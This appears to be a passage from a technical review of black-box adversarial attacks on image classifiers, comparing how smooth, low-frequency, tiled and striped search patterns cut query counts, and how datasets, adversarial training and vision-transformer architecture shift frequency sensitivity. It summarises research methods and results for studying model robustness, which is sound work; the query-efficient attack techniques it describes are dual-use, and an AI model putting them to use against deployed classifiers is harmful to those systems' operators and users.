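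BABIES did best on adversarially trained models. It beat the next-best attack's success rate by 18 to 29 percent in three of four ImageNet tests. Tran and colleagues suggest this is because these models' loss is closer to a parabola. Another possible reason is that adversarial training leaves models relatively more sensitive to low frequencies, as Yin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

### Estimating gradients from smooth patterns

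Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, observed that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. They divided gradients into square tiles and replaced the values in each tile with their average. Even with large tiles, the result pointed in a fairly similar direction to the full gradient.

Their "bandit" attack therefore stores a coarse gradient estimate v, with one value per tile and colour channel. In each round, it draws a random coarse pattern u and enlarges v + δu and v − δu, for a small δ, to the size of the image. It takes a small step from the image along each, queries the model at both points, and adjusts v towards the direction that raised the loss more. It then moves the image along v and keeps v for the next round, because successive gradients are similar.

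Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack on InceptionV3 with and without tiles, keeping v between rounds in both cases. Under an ℓ∞ bound, tiles reduced the average number of queries from 1,781 to 1,117 and the failure rate from 11.6 to 4.6 percent. Under an ℓ2 bound, the average fell from 2,690 to 1,858 and the failure rate from 30.4 to 15.5 percent. These averages cover only successful attacks, so they probably understate the benefit.

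Tiles make the pattern smoother and reduce the number of dimensions by a factor of about 36. A theorem in *QEBA* helps separate the two effects. QEBA is a label-only attack that modifies HopSkipJump, which estimates a gradient at an image on the decision boundary. HopSkipJump adds B small random patterns to that image, one at a time, and checks which side of the boundary each result falls on. It then averages the patterns, after reversing the sign of each one that moved the image to the wrong side.

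Suppose the patterns are perpendicular to each other and come from a subspace of n dimensions. For very small patterns, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is

$$c_n\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}},$$

where c_n is between 2/π and 1, and ρ is the fraction of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace. For a random subspace, ρ is about √(n/d), like α in the bound of Dohmatob and colleagues, so the n cancels out and the estimate is no better than one from the full space.

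With 100 queries on an ImageNet input, the full space gives a cosine of about 0.02. *QEBA* reports ρ = 0.5 for a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions. The expected value for a random subspace of that size is 0.25, so the cosine should double to about 0.04. The paper gives 0.06, slightly more than its own formula allows.

A ρ of 0.5 means a quarter of the gradient's energy is in the subspace. The Carlini–Wagner results of Guo, Frank and Weinberger suggested about 40 percent for an even smaller low-frequency block on ResNet-50. That estimate was rough and may be too high, but the difference may also come from the use of different networks.

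*QEBA* compares three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions. The first consists of 56 × 56 noise enlarged by smooth interpolation, the second of the lowest quarter of DCT frequencies along each axis, and the third of the main components of gradients from five other networks. The table shows how often targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 reached a mean squared error of 0.001 over 50 pairs of ImageNet images.

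| Queries | HopSkipJump (full space) | Interpolation | DCT | Gradient components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

With 50 pairs, a difference of two percentage points is a single attack. Interpolation and the DCT performed equally well, so the benefit doesn't depend on cutting off frequencies exactly. The paper attributes this similarity to both methods relying on neighbouring pixels having similar values. All four attacks started from an image of the target class, so the comparison covers only the search.

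*GSBA^K* also uses low-frequency DCT noise to find a starting point for its search along the boundary. Earlier boundary attacks often started in a random direction or from an image of another class. *GSBA^K* instead adds the noise to the original image, estimates a gradient from the changes in the class scores, and follows it until the image crosses the boundary. This gives the search a better starting point, but finding it takes many queries, so it is not a starting perturbation in the sense of a first guess. The paper cites Guo, Frank and Weinberger and *QEBA* to justify the low-frequency noise.

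### Smoothness or fewer dimensions?

The most direct test is in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* by Li, Ji and colleagues. They ran NES and the bandit attack in different subspaces, with an ℓ2 bound of 5 and at most 2,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Attack and subspace | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, full space | 52.0% | 60.7% | 26.1% |
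| NES, random subspace | 50.7% | 59.0% | 25.1% |
| NES, low-frequency DCT | 79.2% | 78.3% | 48.7% |
| Bandit, full space | 54.1% | 62.9% | 34.0% |
| Bandit, tiles | 74.7% | 78.6% | 55.9% |
| Bandit, low-frequency DCT | 78.3% | 79.5% | 56.8% |

A random subspace brought no improvement, as the theorem in *QEBA* predicts, so reducing the number of dimensions was not enough. Tiles gave most of the improvement that the DCT did, and the gap was under one percentage point on two of the three networks. The gap may not be due to frequency, because Li and colleagues tuned the size of the DCT subspace for each network but used the bandit attack's default tiles.

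The two methods reduce dimensionality similarly. For a 224 × 224 image with three colour channels, a DCT cut with factor 4 keeps 56 frequencies along each axis, which leaves 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 dimensions. Tiles of 4 × 4 pixels form a 56 × 56 grid, which also leaves 9,408 dimensions.

To compare their spectra, give every DCT coefficient or every tile an independent random value. Averaging the wave with index j over tiles four pixels wide multiplies its strength by

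$$g_j=\frac{\sin(\pi j/112)}{4\sin(\pi j/448)}.$$

This factor, g_j, falls from 1 at j = 0 to about 0.66 at j = 55. The average of g_j² over the 56 lowest frequencies is 0.79, so along one axis these frequencies are expected to contain 79 percent of a random tile pattern's energy. Over both axes, the share is 0.79², or 62 percent. The rest is at higher frequencies, which form the tiles' sharp edges.

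| Random pattern | Dimensions | Energy in lowest 1/8 per axis | Energy in lowest 1/4 per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT cut, factor 4 | 9,408 | 25% | 100% |
| Tiles of 4 × 4 pixels | 9,408 | 22% | 62% |
| Vertical stripes | 672 | 12.5% | 25% |
| White noise | 150,528 | 1.6% | 6.3% |

Suppose that a quarter of the gradient's energy is in the lowest quarter of frequencies per axis, in line with the figure from *QEBA*, and that the energy is spread evenly within that block and evenly outside it. For a roughly linear classifier, noise from the DCT cut would shift the score twice as much as white noise of the same length, and tile noise 1.7 times as much. The experiments could easily miss such a small difference between DCT and tile noise. They support searching with smooth patterns, but they don't show that the DCT's sharp frequency limit matters.

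Li and colleagues also built an attack, PPBA, that searches the low-frequency subspace. Each step changes the strength of every wave by −0.01, 0 or +0.01, favouring the changes that have most often lowered the loss. On ResNet-50, choosing changes this way rather than uniformly at random raised the success rate from 82.9 to 84.8 percent and cut the average number of queries per successful attack from 540 to 430. PPBA starts with no perturbation, so its results also concern only the search.

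They also ran the basic iterative method, an attack with access to the gradients, and the average ℓ2 length of its perturbations on ResNet-50 fell from 4.03 to 2.06 when they restricted it to low frequencies. The fall must come from how this attack takes its steps, not from low frequencies allowing shorter perturbations, because the shortest perturbation in a subspace can never be shorter than the shortest in the full space. They call the result consistent with Guo, Frank and Weinberger, but those three found longer perturbations under the restriction.

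### Inherited frequency limits

Later attacks reused the limit of 1/8, which Guo, Frank and Weinberger had found best for random noise on a ResNet-50. SimBA-DCT started from that fraction, and BABIES later used both the fraction and SimBA-DCT's increments of 1/32 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues raised the starting fraction to 5/8 because the images are small, but a search that starts with more than half of the frequencies is hardly a low-frequency search.

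Li and colleagues tested the limit again on 100 separate images and chose 1,500 dimensions for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for InceptionV3, which takes larger images. If each channel keeps an equal square block of frequencies, these are ratios of about 1/10, 1/9 and 1/8. This is good evidence that the usual limit suits ordinary ImageNet networks, though all three tested networks are convolutional.

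Ilyas and colleagues tested the tile size less. They chose tiles of 6 × 6 pixels by trying settings on InceptionV3, then used the same size on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The full attack still needed about half as many queries as NES on those two networks, but they ran the version without tiles only on InceptionV3.

### Smooth patterns as first guesses

*Guessing Smart* tests Perlin noise both as a search distribution and as a blind guess. The search experiment used targeted boundary attacks on InceptionV3, all starting from the same images. Within 15,000 queries, drawing the sideways steps from Perlin noise instead of white noise raised the success rate from 33 to 57 percent. Concentrating the steps on pixels where the current image still differed from the original gave 44 percent with white noise and 80 percent with Perlin noise.

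The blind guesses took place in a 2018 NeurIPS competition on 64 × 64 pixel images. The attack added random noise of a fixed ℓ2 length to the original image and reduced the length whenever a guess fooled the model. The model's earlier answers affected the length of the noise but not its pattern. After 1,000 queries per image, the median length of the best perturbation was 11.15 with white noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise.

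This is fairly direct evidence for smooth starting perturbations, since every guess was a new pattern generated independently of the search. But the result is the best of up to 1,000 guesses, so it doesn't show how often the first would succeed. The targets were also the competition's five most robust models, and most of the winning models had apparently used a form of adversarial training. Low-frequency noise may work better against such models than against ordinary ones.

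Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested single patterns made from two kinds of computer-graphics noise, under an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255. They passed Perlin noise through a sine function, which turns its smooth hills into winding bands. Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped patch across the image. Each kind has only four parameters, such as the width and direction of the stripes.

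They drew 1,000 random patterns of each kind and added every pattern to 5,000 ImageNet images. They compared these with random noise that set every value to +16/255 or −16/255, so no structured pattern could have a larger L2 norm than the noise. The table gives the percentage of images that InceptionV3 misclassified with each kind of pattern; it misclassified 22.3 percent of the clean images.

| Pattern | Worst | Median | Best |
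|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 |
| Gabor noise | 24.7 | 49.1 | 61.8 |
| Perlin noise with bands | 26.4 | 57.7 | 73.2 |

The median Perlin pattern must have fooled the network on at least 46 percent of the images it had classified correctly, and the best on at least 66 percent. These are high rates for a single query, although the attack was allowed somewhat larger perturbations than the 0.05 limit in the Square Attack experiments. The worst patterns did no better than random noise, so an attacker has to choose the parameters well.

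An attacker who sees the scores can choose the pattern's four parameters with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the parameters and uses it to pick the next set to try. With at most 1,000 queries per image on InceptionV3, this succeeded on 92.8 percent of images and took an average of 8.4 queries, compared with 91.6 percent and 36.3 queries for parameters chosen at random. Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 queries increased the success rate of Bayesian optimisation by only 1.2 percentage points. For the remaining images, four parameters were probably too few to describe a pattern that worked.

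*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also uses Bayesian optimisation, but the attacker sees only labels and searches over a basis of Fourier waves.

Lower-frequency versions of these patterns were not always more successful. Co and colleagues tested five networks and found that wider stripes of Gabor noise were associated with higher success on all of them. With Perlin noise, thinner and more frequent bands were associated with higher success on the four networks without adversarial training. The fifth, trained with a form of adversarial training, was more vulnerable to wide bands with both kinds of noise. Co and colleagues suggest that the gradient-based attacks used in its training produced mostly high-frequency perturbations, so the training gave less protection against coarse patterns.

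## 2020–2026: how datasets and training change the frequency pattern

Low-frequency searches needed fewer queries on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, and low-frequency perturbations were particularly effective against adversarially trained models. From 2020 on, several groups measured frequency sensitivity across more datasets and training methods and found that it depends on both, so no single frequency band is best to search on every model. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in how they defined and scaled frequency.

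### Distance to the boundary in each band

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how far an image must move within a narrow band of DCT frequencies before its predicted class changes. They call this distance the margin. For a band S and a classifier F, it is

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x).$$

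They estimated the margin with DeepFool, restricting its perturbations to the waves in S. A small margin means the model is sensitive to that band. All the bands for a dataset had the same number of dimensions, so differences between their margins came from frequency.

Margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones on ImageNet and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but they were much more even on CIFAR-10. Different convolutional networks trained on the same dataset gave similar results. When the researchers replaced the DCT waves with random perpendicular directions, the differences disappeared.

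Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that this explains why low-frequency attacks save queries. The explanation also fits the CIFAR-10 result. If the boundary is about equally close in every band, an attacker gains nothing by searching only one, and neither Sharma and colleagues nor the tests of SimBA-DCT found a benefit on that dataset.

The main measurements used waves with similar frequencies along both axes. They left out nearly all the waves in the Square Attack's vertical stripes, because those waves have zero vertical frequency. The researchers also sampled blocks from the whole DCT grid and found the same general trend, but they did not test stripes separately.

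### Changing the training images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result to find out whether the pattern came from the networks or the data. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, though not as an exact mirror image. A ResNet-50 still classified 68 percent of the swapped ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76 percent when trained and tested on ordinary images. A convolutional network can therefore depend mainly on high frequencies if they carry the label information.

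Removing all but the lowest 16 of the 32 frequencies along each axis from the CIFAR-10 training images made a DenseNet-121 almost unaffected by high-frequency perturbations and lowered its accuracy on unfiltered test images from 93 to 90 percent. A few extra rounds of training on filtered images had the same effect on a network already trained on unfiltered ones. A network trained only on unfiltered images classified just 27 percent of the filtered images correctly.

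Their explanation is that a network places its decision boundary close to the data only along directions that help it tell the training classes apart. They illustrated this with 100-dimensional points whose class depended on one direction. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 102 in a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it.

A dataset limits which frequencies can be useful to a network, and training determines which of them it uses. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits largely ignored high frequencies, but one trained on digits with the low frequencies removed reached 98.7 percent accuracy on similarly filtered test images.

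*It Is All About Data*, a 2023 survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, lists image frequency among the properties of training data that affect robustness. It recommends training on a diverse range of frequencies to avoid a bias that attackers can exploit.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet compared

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues made the dataset the centre of their argument in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. They compared CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a collection of smaller images drawn from ImageNet. Their first measurement had four steps:

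1. Run a PGD attack on each validation image under an ℓ∞ bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbation.
3. Apply the DCT to this gradient.
4. Average the result over the validation set.

In a ResNet-18 trained ordinarily on CIFAR-10, these gradients were strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them towards low frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, they were already strongest at low to middle frequencies after ordinary training, and adversarial training concentrated them further.

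The gradient measures the model's sensitivity near the perturbed image. Maiya and colleagues treat it as proportional to the perturbation, but the sign step makes this only approximately true under an ℓ∞ bound. They also tested the frequencies directly with an attack called DCT-PGD, which keeps only chosen frequencies of the gradient at each step.

Each attack used one of 64 frequencies, numbered from low to high. Higher-frequency attacks succeeded more often on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, while lower-frequency attacks succeeded more often on the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, the overall trend was the same for both types of training, although adversarial training improved robustness at every frequency.

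In a third experiment, the researchers removed frequencies from the training images. They trained 36 models per dataset, varying the frequency band and the fraction of it they removed. Removing 90 percent of the lowest quarter of frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had almost no effect on TinyImageNet or ImageNet, so ImageNet's greater difficulty alone does not explain the large loss at low frequencies.

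Maiya and colleagues conclude that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset and are not inherently high or low. This dependence held for a VGG-16 network and for attacks under an ℓ2 bound. However, TinyImageNet comes from ImageNet, so the study compares only two independent sources of images.

### Does image size explain the difference?

CIFAR-10 images contain waves of at most 16 cycles across the image, so their entire spectrum fits into the lowest seventh of the ImageNet range. If networks relied on shapes of the same size relative to the image, such as those captured by waves of up to 16 cycles, a CIFAR-10 model would be sensitive to its whole spectrum and an ImageNet model only to low frequencies.

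A difference in image size would explain the results from the two datasets, as Sharma and colleagues and the SimBA paper had suggested. But when Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images before training, the models behaved much as before.

Results on other small images also count against this explanation. MNIST digits are only 28 pixels wide, yet networks trained on them are mainly sensitive to low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues found the same for SVHN, a set of 32-pixel photographs of house numbers. Image size still affects the frequency limit an attacker should choose, since the lowest eighth along each axis means 28 frequencies on ImageNet but only 4 on CIFAR-10.

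### Different models of the same dataset

Krishnamachari and colleagues turned the gradient's spectrum into a measure of Fourier sensitivity. If F is the Fourier transform of the loss's pixel gradient, the sensitivity at ring k is

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|F(u,v)|^2},$$

where r(u, v) is the distance from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. They average P_k over 1,000 images.

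By this measure, ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models were most sensitive to high frequencies. ImageNet models were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Ring totals are biased toward high frequencies, so the ImageNet peak is compatible with the small low-frequency margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found. The same bias makes the low-frequency result for SVHN more convincing.

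The researchers then changed the models' frequency sensitivity without changing the dataset, by penalizing gradient energy outside a chosen frequency range during training. This produced CIFAR-10 models sensitive mainly to low, middle or high frequencies, and the PGD perturbations against each model shifted accordingly. The low-frequency model classified 87 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary one. On images filtered to keep only frequencies of up to 5 cycles, the low-frequency model still reached 78 percent, while the ordinary one fell to 19 percent.

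*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three ResNet-18 models on each dataset. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one was trained only on low-frequency versions of the images, filtered to keep the lower half of the frequencies along each axis. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

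| Dataset and training | Filtered images | Full images | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 46.7 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, low-frequency images | 91.5 | 92.0 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 78.6 | 82.0 | 51.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 18.4 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, low-frequency images | 56.8 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial | 32.2 | 46.6 | 23.3 |

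Fourier heat maps showed that ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while the Tiny ImageNet model was much more sensitive to low ones. In another test, the researchers filtered PGD perturbations before adding them to images. The high-frequency part did more damage than a low-frequency part with the same number of waves on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

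CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, so this is further evidence that image size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The result also depends heavily on the method, since the gradient measure had placed both datasets' sensitivity at high frequencies.

The table does not fully fit the study's conclusion that attacks concentrate on the frequencies a model uses. The ordinary Tiny ImageNet model lost more than two-thirds of its accuracy when the upper half of the frequencies was removed, so it used those frequencies, yet low-frequency perturbations harmed it most. Testing which frequencies a model needs to recognise clean images is therefore not a reliable way to choose a search band.

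Some models are about equally vulnerable to low- and high-frequency perturbations. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports PGD attacks on vision-language models, using 400 samples and an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. Attacks limited to low frequencies succeeded on 79 percent of samples and those limited to high frequencies on 82 percent, a difference of 13 samples.

### Later measurements of adversarially trained models

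The shift towards low frequencies that Yin and colleagues observed after adversarial training has held up in later work. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were most sensitive to low frequencies on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and across several ImageNet architectures. The shift is large on CIFAR-10, where ordinary models are sensitive to high frequencies, and smaller on datasets where ordinary models already favour low frequencies.

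Huang and colleagues also saw the shift on ImageNet. Architecture could account for part of the difference between their ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The ImageNet model was a vision transformer, and *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports lower effective frequencies for transformers than for convolutional networks.

Huang and colleagues also tested a classifier built on the internal features of a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. Even without adversarial training, it was less sensitive to high frequencies than an ordinary classifier. It also resisted small perturbations better, but much less well than an adversarially trained model.

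Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the margins in every frequency band on all three datasets, most of all at high frequencies. This supports Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training mainly removes weaknesses outside the low frequencies.

On CIFAR-10, however, the energy of the perturbations used in that training stayed concentrated at low frequencies throughout. Co and colleagues had suggested that adversarial training protects less against coarse patterns because its perturbations are mostly high-frequency. That cannot be the reason here, although their model used a different dataset. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that small changes to the training images in one set of directions can make a network ignore information in others.

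Training can help models resist low-frequency perturbations. Maiya and colleagues trained 64 models per dataset, each on perturbations at a single frequency. The models resisted later attacks at the frequency used in training, even when that frequency was low. Training at middle or high frequencies protected against a wider range of attacks than training at low frequencies did.

They also varied the balance between low and high frequencies in adversarial training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, giving more weight to low frequencies increased robustness and reduced accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply. A developer who expects low-frequency attacks can therefore train against them, which might remove some of the advantage of a low-frequency start.

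Sensitivity to low frequencies does not itself make a model robust. The CIFAR-10 model trained on low-frequency images classified almost no images correctly under PGD. In 2026, Shao and colleagues found a weaker separation between low-frequency sensitivity and robustness in ImageNet networks. Training these networks to match recordings of human brain activity made them more robust. Across the trained networks and their controls, robustness rose with the share of perturbation energy below 3.5 cycles per image and between 28 and 56 cycles. It fell with the share between 7 and 14 cycles and between 56 and 112.

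To test whether frequency caused the improvement, they trained other networks on images scrambled outside a chosen frequency band. Pushing networks towards low frequencies increased robustness only modestly, although it changed their frequency profile much more than using the brain recordings had. Pushing them towards the band from 28 to 56 cycles did not increase robustness and sometimes reduced it.

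### Finer bands and the wavelet result

Dividing a spectrum into just "low" and "high" can make consistent results look contradictory. Suppose an ImageNet model is sensitive only to waves between 14 and 56 cycles. A researcher who calls the lowest eighth of the range "low" will conclude that the model is sensitive to high frequencies, while one who calls the lower half "low" will conclude that it is sensitive to low frequencies. If they used narrower bands, both would find the same peak.

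In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried to resolve such conflicts with wavelet packets. A pair of filters splits the image into a low band, a, and a high band, d, each with half as many samples. The same filters then split both bands again. Three rounds produce eight bands, each labelled with three letters.

They ran two gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, then calculated the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed images in each band. Lower similarity means a larger disturbance relative to the image. After one split, the average similarity was 0.999 in the low band and 0.783 in the high band. After three splits, the two lowest averages were 0.647 in daa and 0.692 in dad.

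The researchers read daa as the high part of a low-frequency band, and concluded that perturbations occur mainly in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands. *A frequency-driven black box adversarial attack method* (Zhang, Zeng and Liu, 2026) repeats this claim. However, the 2024 paper's conclusion instead places most perturbations in the lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands.

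The published numbers suggest that the labels list the first split first, which would make daa part of the original high band. A band's similarity should normally lie between those of its two halves, and with this reading it does for all six bands that split further. With the researchers' reading, da has a similarity of 0.68, which is lower than both of its halves (0.90 and 0.85).

Halving the number of samples also reverses the order of frequencies in a high band, so daa would contain the highest frequencies in the image. The full order would be as follows:

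| Band, from lowest to highest frequency | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| aaa | 0.9996 |
| aad | 0.9713 |
| add | 0.9385 |
| ada | 0.8994 |
| dda | 0.8506 |
| ddd | 0.7702 |
| dad | 0.6915 |
| daa | 0.6473 |

The similarity then falls steadily as frequency rises, and no middle band stands out. A photograph's energy also falls with frequency, so even a perturbation with a flat spectrum would produce a decline. If the perturbation is unrelated to the image within a band and has q times the image's energy there, the similarity is 1/√(1+q). By this estimate, the perturbation has about 0.08 percent of the image's energy in aaa and 140 percent in daa. Most of the difference between these two bands could come from the image.

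Zhang and colleagues also built a score-based attack that searches selected bands. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, searching only aaa succeeded on 95.5 percent of images and took an average of 182 queries. Searching only daa, the most disturbed band, gave the worst result of the three they tested, succeeding on 63.7 percent of images with an average of 263 queries. Combining aaa, daa and dad raised the success rate to 99.5 percent but took an average of 235 queries.

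The strong result for aaa is hard to reconcile with the finding that CIFAR-10 models are most sensitive to high frequencies. Testing the attack's other five bands separately might have helped to explain the result, but Zhang and colleagues did not do so.

### How definitions and scaling change the answer

Whether stripes count as low-frequency depends on the definition. The table applies three definitions to the Square Attack's random vertical stripes and to white noise, both for a 224-pixel image. JPEG numbers the 64 waves in an 8 × 8 block in zigzag order, and Maiya and colleagues call the first half of that order low-frequency.

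| Definition of "low" | Energy of vertical stripes | Energy of white noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest eighth along each axis, as in Guo and colleagues' best random-noise test | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Within 37 cycles of zero, as in the low-frequency penalty of Krishnamachari and colleagues | 33% | 9% |
| First half of the JPEG zigzag order | 100% | 50% |

The zigzag order roughly ranks waves by the sum of their horizontal and vertical frequencies, so a wave that is very fine from left to right but constant from top to bottom falls in the first half. Sharma and colleagues classify the same wave as high-frequency. A finding that ImageNet models are vulnerable to "low" frequencies could therefore support a striped start or count against it, depending on how "low" is defined.

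The studies also scale their results differently. Huang and colleagues rescaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, which makes its shape easy to compare but hides how sensitive the model is overall. An adversarially trained model can therefore have a bright peak at low frequencies and still be harder to fool there than an ordinary model. Maiya and colleagues adjusted their gradient images with histogram equalisation, which spreads the brightness levels out evenly, so the images show which frequencies rank highest but not how far they exceed the others.

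The choice of norm seems to matter less, since Maiya and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both found similar patterns under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ bounds. But an ℓ∞ attack limited to one band puts some energy outside it, because replacing each value with its sign adds new frequencies. If the values are roughly normally distributed, up to 36 percent of the energy can fall outside the band. The low-frequency and high-frequency ℓ∞ attacks in these comparisons may therefore overlap, which would make the difference in the model's sensitivity to the two bands look smaller than it is.

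## 2021–2026: vision transformers and other architectures

Nearly all the evidence for striped and low-frequency patterns comes from convolutional networks. If a vision transformer trained on the same photographs responds to different frequencies, the architecture must matter too. But the transformers and convolutional networks being compared often also differ in training data, augmentation or image size.

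### Small filters and high frequencies

In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that small convolutional filters bias a network towards high frequencies. They take it as established that perturbations of convolutional networks are mainly high-frequency and cite Yin and colleagues, who had reported a flat spectrum for ordinary training. The proposed mechanism could also account for a flat spectrum, because it explains why convolutional networks aren't confined to low frequencies.

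The mechanism rests on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a pattern confined to a few pixels must spread over many frequencies. In one dimension, a filter three pixels wide can have at most about 36 percent of its energy in the lowest eighth of frequencies, whatever its weights. A filter 16 pixels wide can have about 98 percent there. Stacked linear layers multiply their frequency responses, so a deep network could still respond most strongly to low frequencies by blurring repeatedly. The uncertainty principle makes a broad response likely but doesn't force a peak at high frequencies.

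Sharing the same weights at every position matters as well. Earlier theory covered linear networks with L convolutional layers whose filters are as wide as the image. Among the solutions that fit the training data, training favours those with a small value of

$$\|\hat{\beta}\|_{2/L},$$

where β̂ is the Fourier transform of the network's combined weights. For L = 2 this is the sum of the absolute values, which is small when only a few frequencies have large weights. The theory doesn't determine whether those frequencies are low or high. Ortega Caro and colleagues propose that small filters tip the balance towards high ones.

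The researchers trained small networks of four types on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD. Perturbations against networks with small shared filters contained a lot of high-frequency energy, especially with three hidden layers. Networks with equally small filters but separate weights at each position had much less, so small filters alone were not enough to produce it. The researchers also varied the filter size from 3 × 3 to 32 × 32 pixels, the full width of the image. The high-frequency share of the learned weights fell as the filters grew.

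The clearest result comes from a signal hidden in the training and test images. Every class had its own faint pattern, confined to low, middle or high frequencies, so a network that used the pattern could classify almost perfectly. The table gives the deeper linear networks' accuracy in percent. Without the signal, linear networks of these types reached 35 to 41 percent.

| Network | Low-frequency signal | Middle | High |
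|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters | 100 | 94 | 98 |
| Image-wide shared filters | 100 | 40 | 41 |
| Small filters, separate weights | 100 | 47 | 55 |
| Fully connected | 100 | 46 | 41 |

The signal was much stronger at low frequencies to compensate for photographs having more energy there, so comparisons between columns mean little. Within each column, every network received the same images, and only the one with small shared filters used the finer signals well.

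On MNIST, the perturbations had similar spectra for all four types of network. The researchers attribute this to the lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits. Their result agrees with the dataset effects that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured. A network with small filters readily picks up fine detail, but only if the detail helps it classify images.

Ortega Caro and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide, and compared them with a ResNet-18 that they stopped training at a similar accuracy, about 80 percent. The transformers' perturbations had more low-frequency energy than the ResNet's. Smaller patches moved the energy towards higher frequencies, while giving each patch position its own input weights, instead of sharing them, moved it towards lower frequencies. PGD still fooled the transformers on at least 99.7 percent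 of images, so the different spectrum did not make them harder to attack.

### Stripes and waves inside a patch

A standard vision transformer splits a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It uses the same matrix E to turn the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector. This step is a convolution with 16 × 16 filters that move 16 pixels at a time. Because the step is linear, adding a perturbation δ_p to patch p shifts that patch's vector by Eδ_p, whatever the image contains.

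The Square Attack's stripes give each patch 16 columns, each with a random sign in every channel. Ignoring clipping, the 14 patches in a vertical line receive the same pattern, so their vectors all shift by the same amount. The whole perturbation contains only 14 different patch patterns, compared with 196 in white noise.

By contrast, a smooth wave with five cycles across the image has cycles about 45 pixels long, so a single patch contains roughly a third of a cycle, which looks like a gentle ramp or hill. Neighbouring patches differ mainly in overall brightness. Even the finest wave in the low-frequency subspace of ratio r = 1/8 doesn't quite complete a cycle within one patch along either axis.

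If a filter averages one colour channel over a 16×16 patch, a constant perturbation of ±ε changes its output by ε. Random vertical stripes change it by ε/4 (root mean square), because the 16 columns partly cancel, and white noise changes it by ε/16. For this filter, stripes would be a better start than noise but a worse one than coarse blocks. If the filter instead subtracts every second column from its neighbour, a constant perturbation has no effect, while the figures for stripes and noise stay the same. The best start for a transformer therefore depends on its learned filters, as it does for a convolutional network.

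Andriushchenko and colleagues' argument for squares does depend on convolution, because it counts the positions at which a small filter fits inside the square.

### Accuracy under noise from one band

In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) added random noise from narrow frequency bands to images and measured the loss of accuracy. High-frequency noise harmed a ResNet most, while a vision transformer was robust to it and more vulnerable to low-frequency noise. They trained their networks from scratch for 300 passes through the data with the same style of augmentation, so extra pretraining can't explain the difference.

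The test extracts each frequency band from white noise, and its formula doesn't rescale the result. If the bands are rings around zero frequency, the outer ones contain more waves and so more energy. That would exaggerate the harm from high frequencies and make the transformer's resistance to them more convincing. The test is relevant to starting perturbations because its noise is random and not fitted to the model, but it doesn't compare smooth noise with stripes under an ℓ∞ bound.

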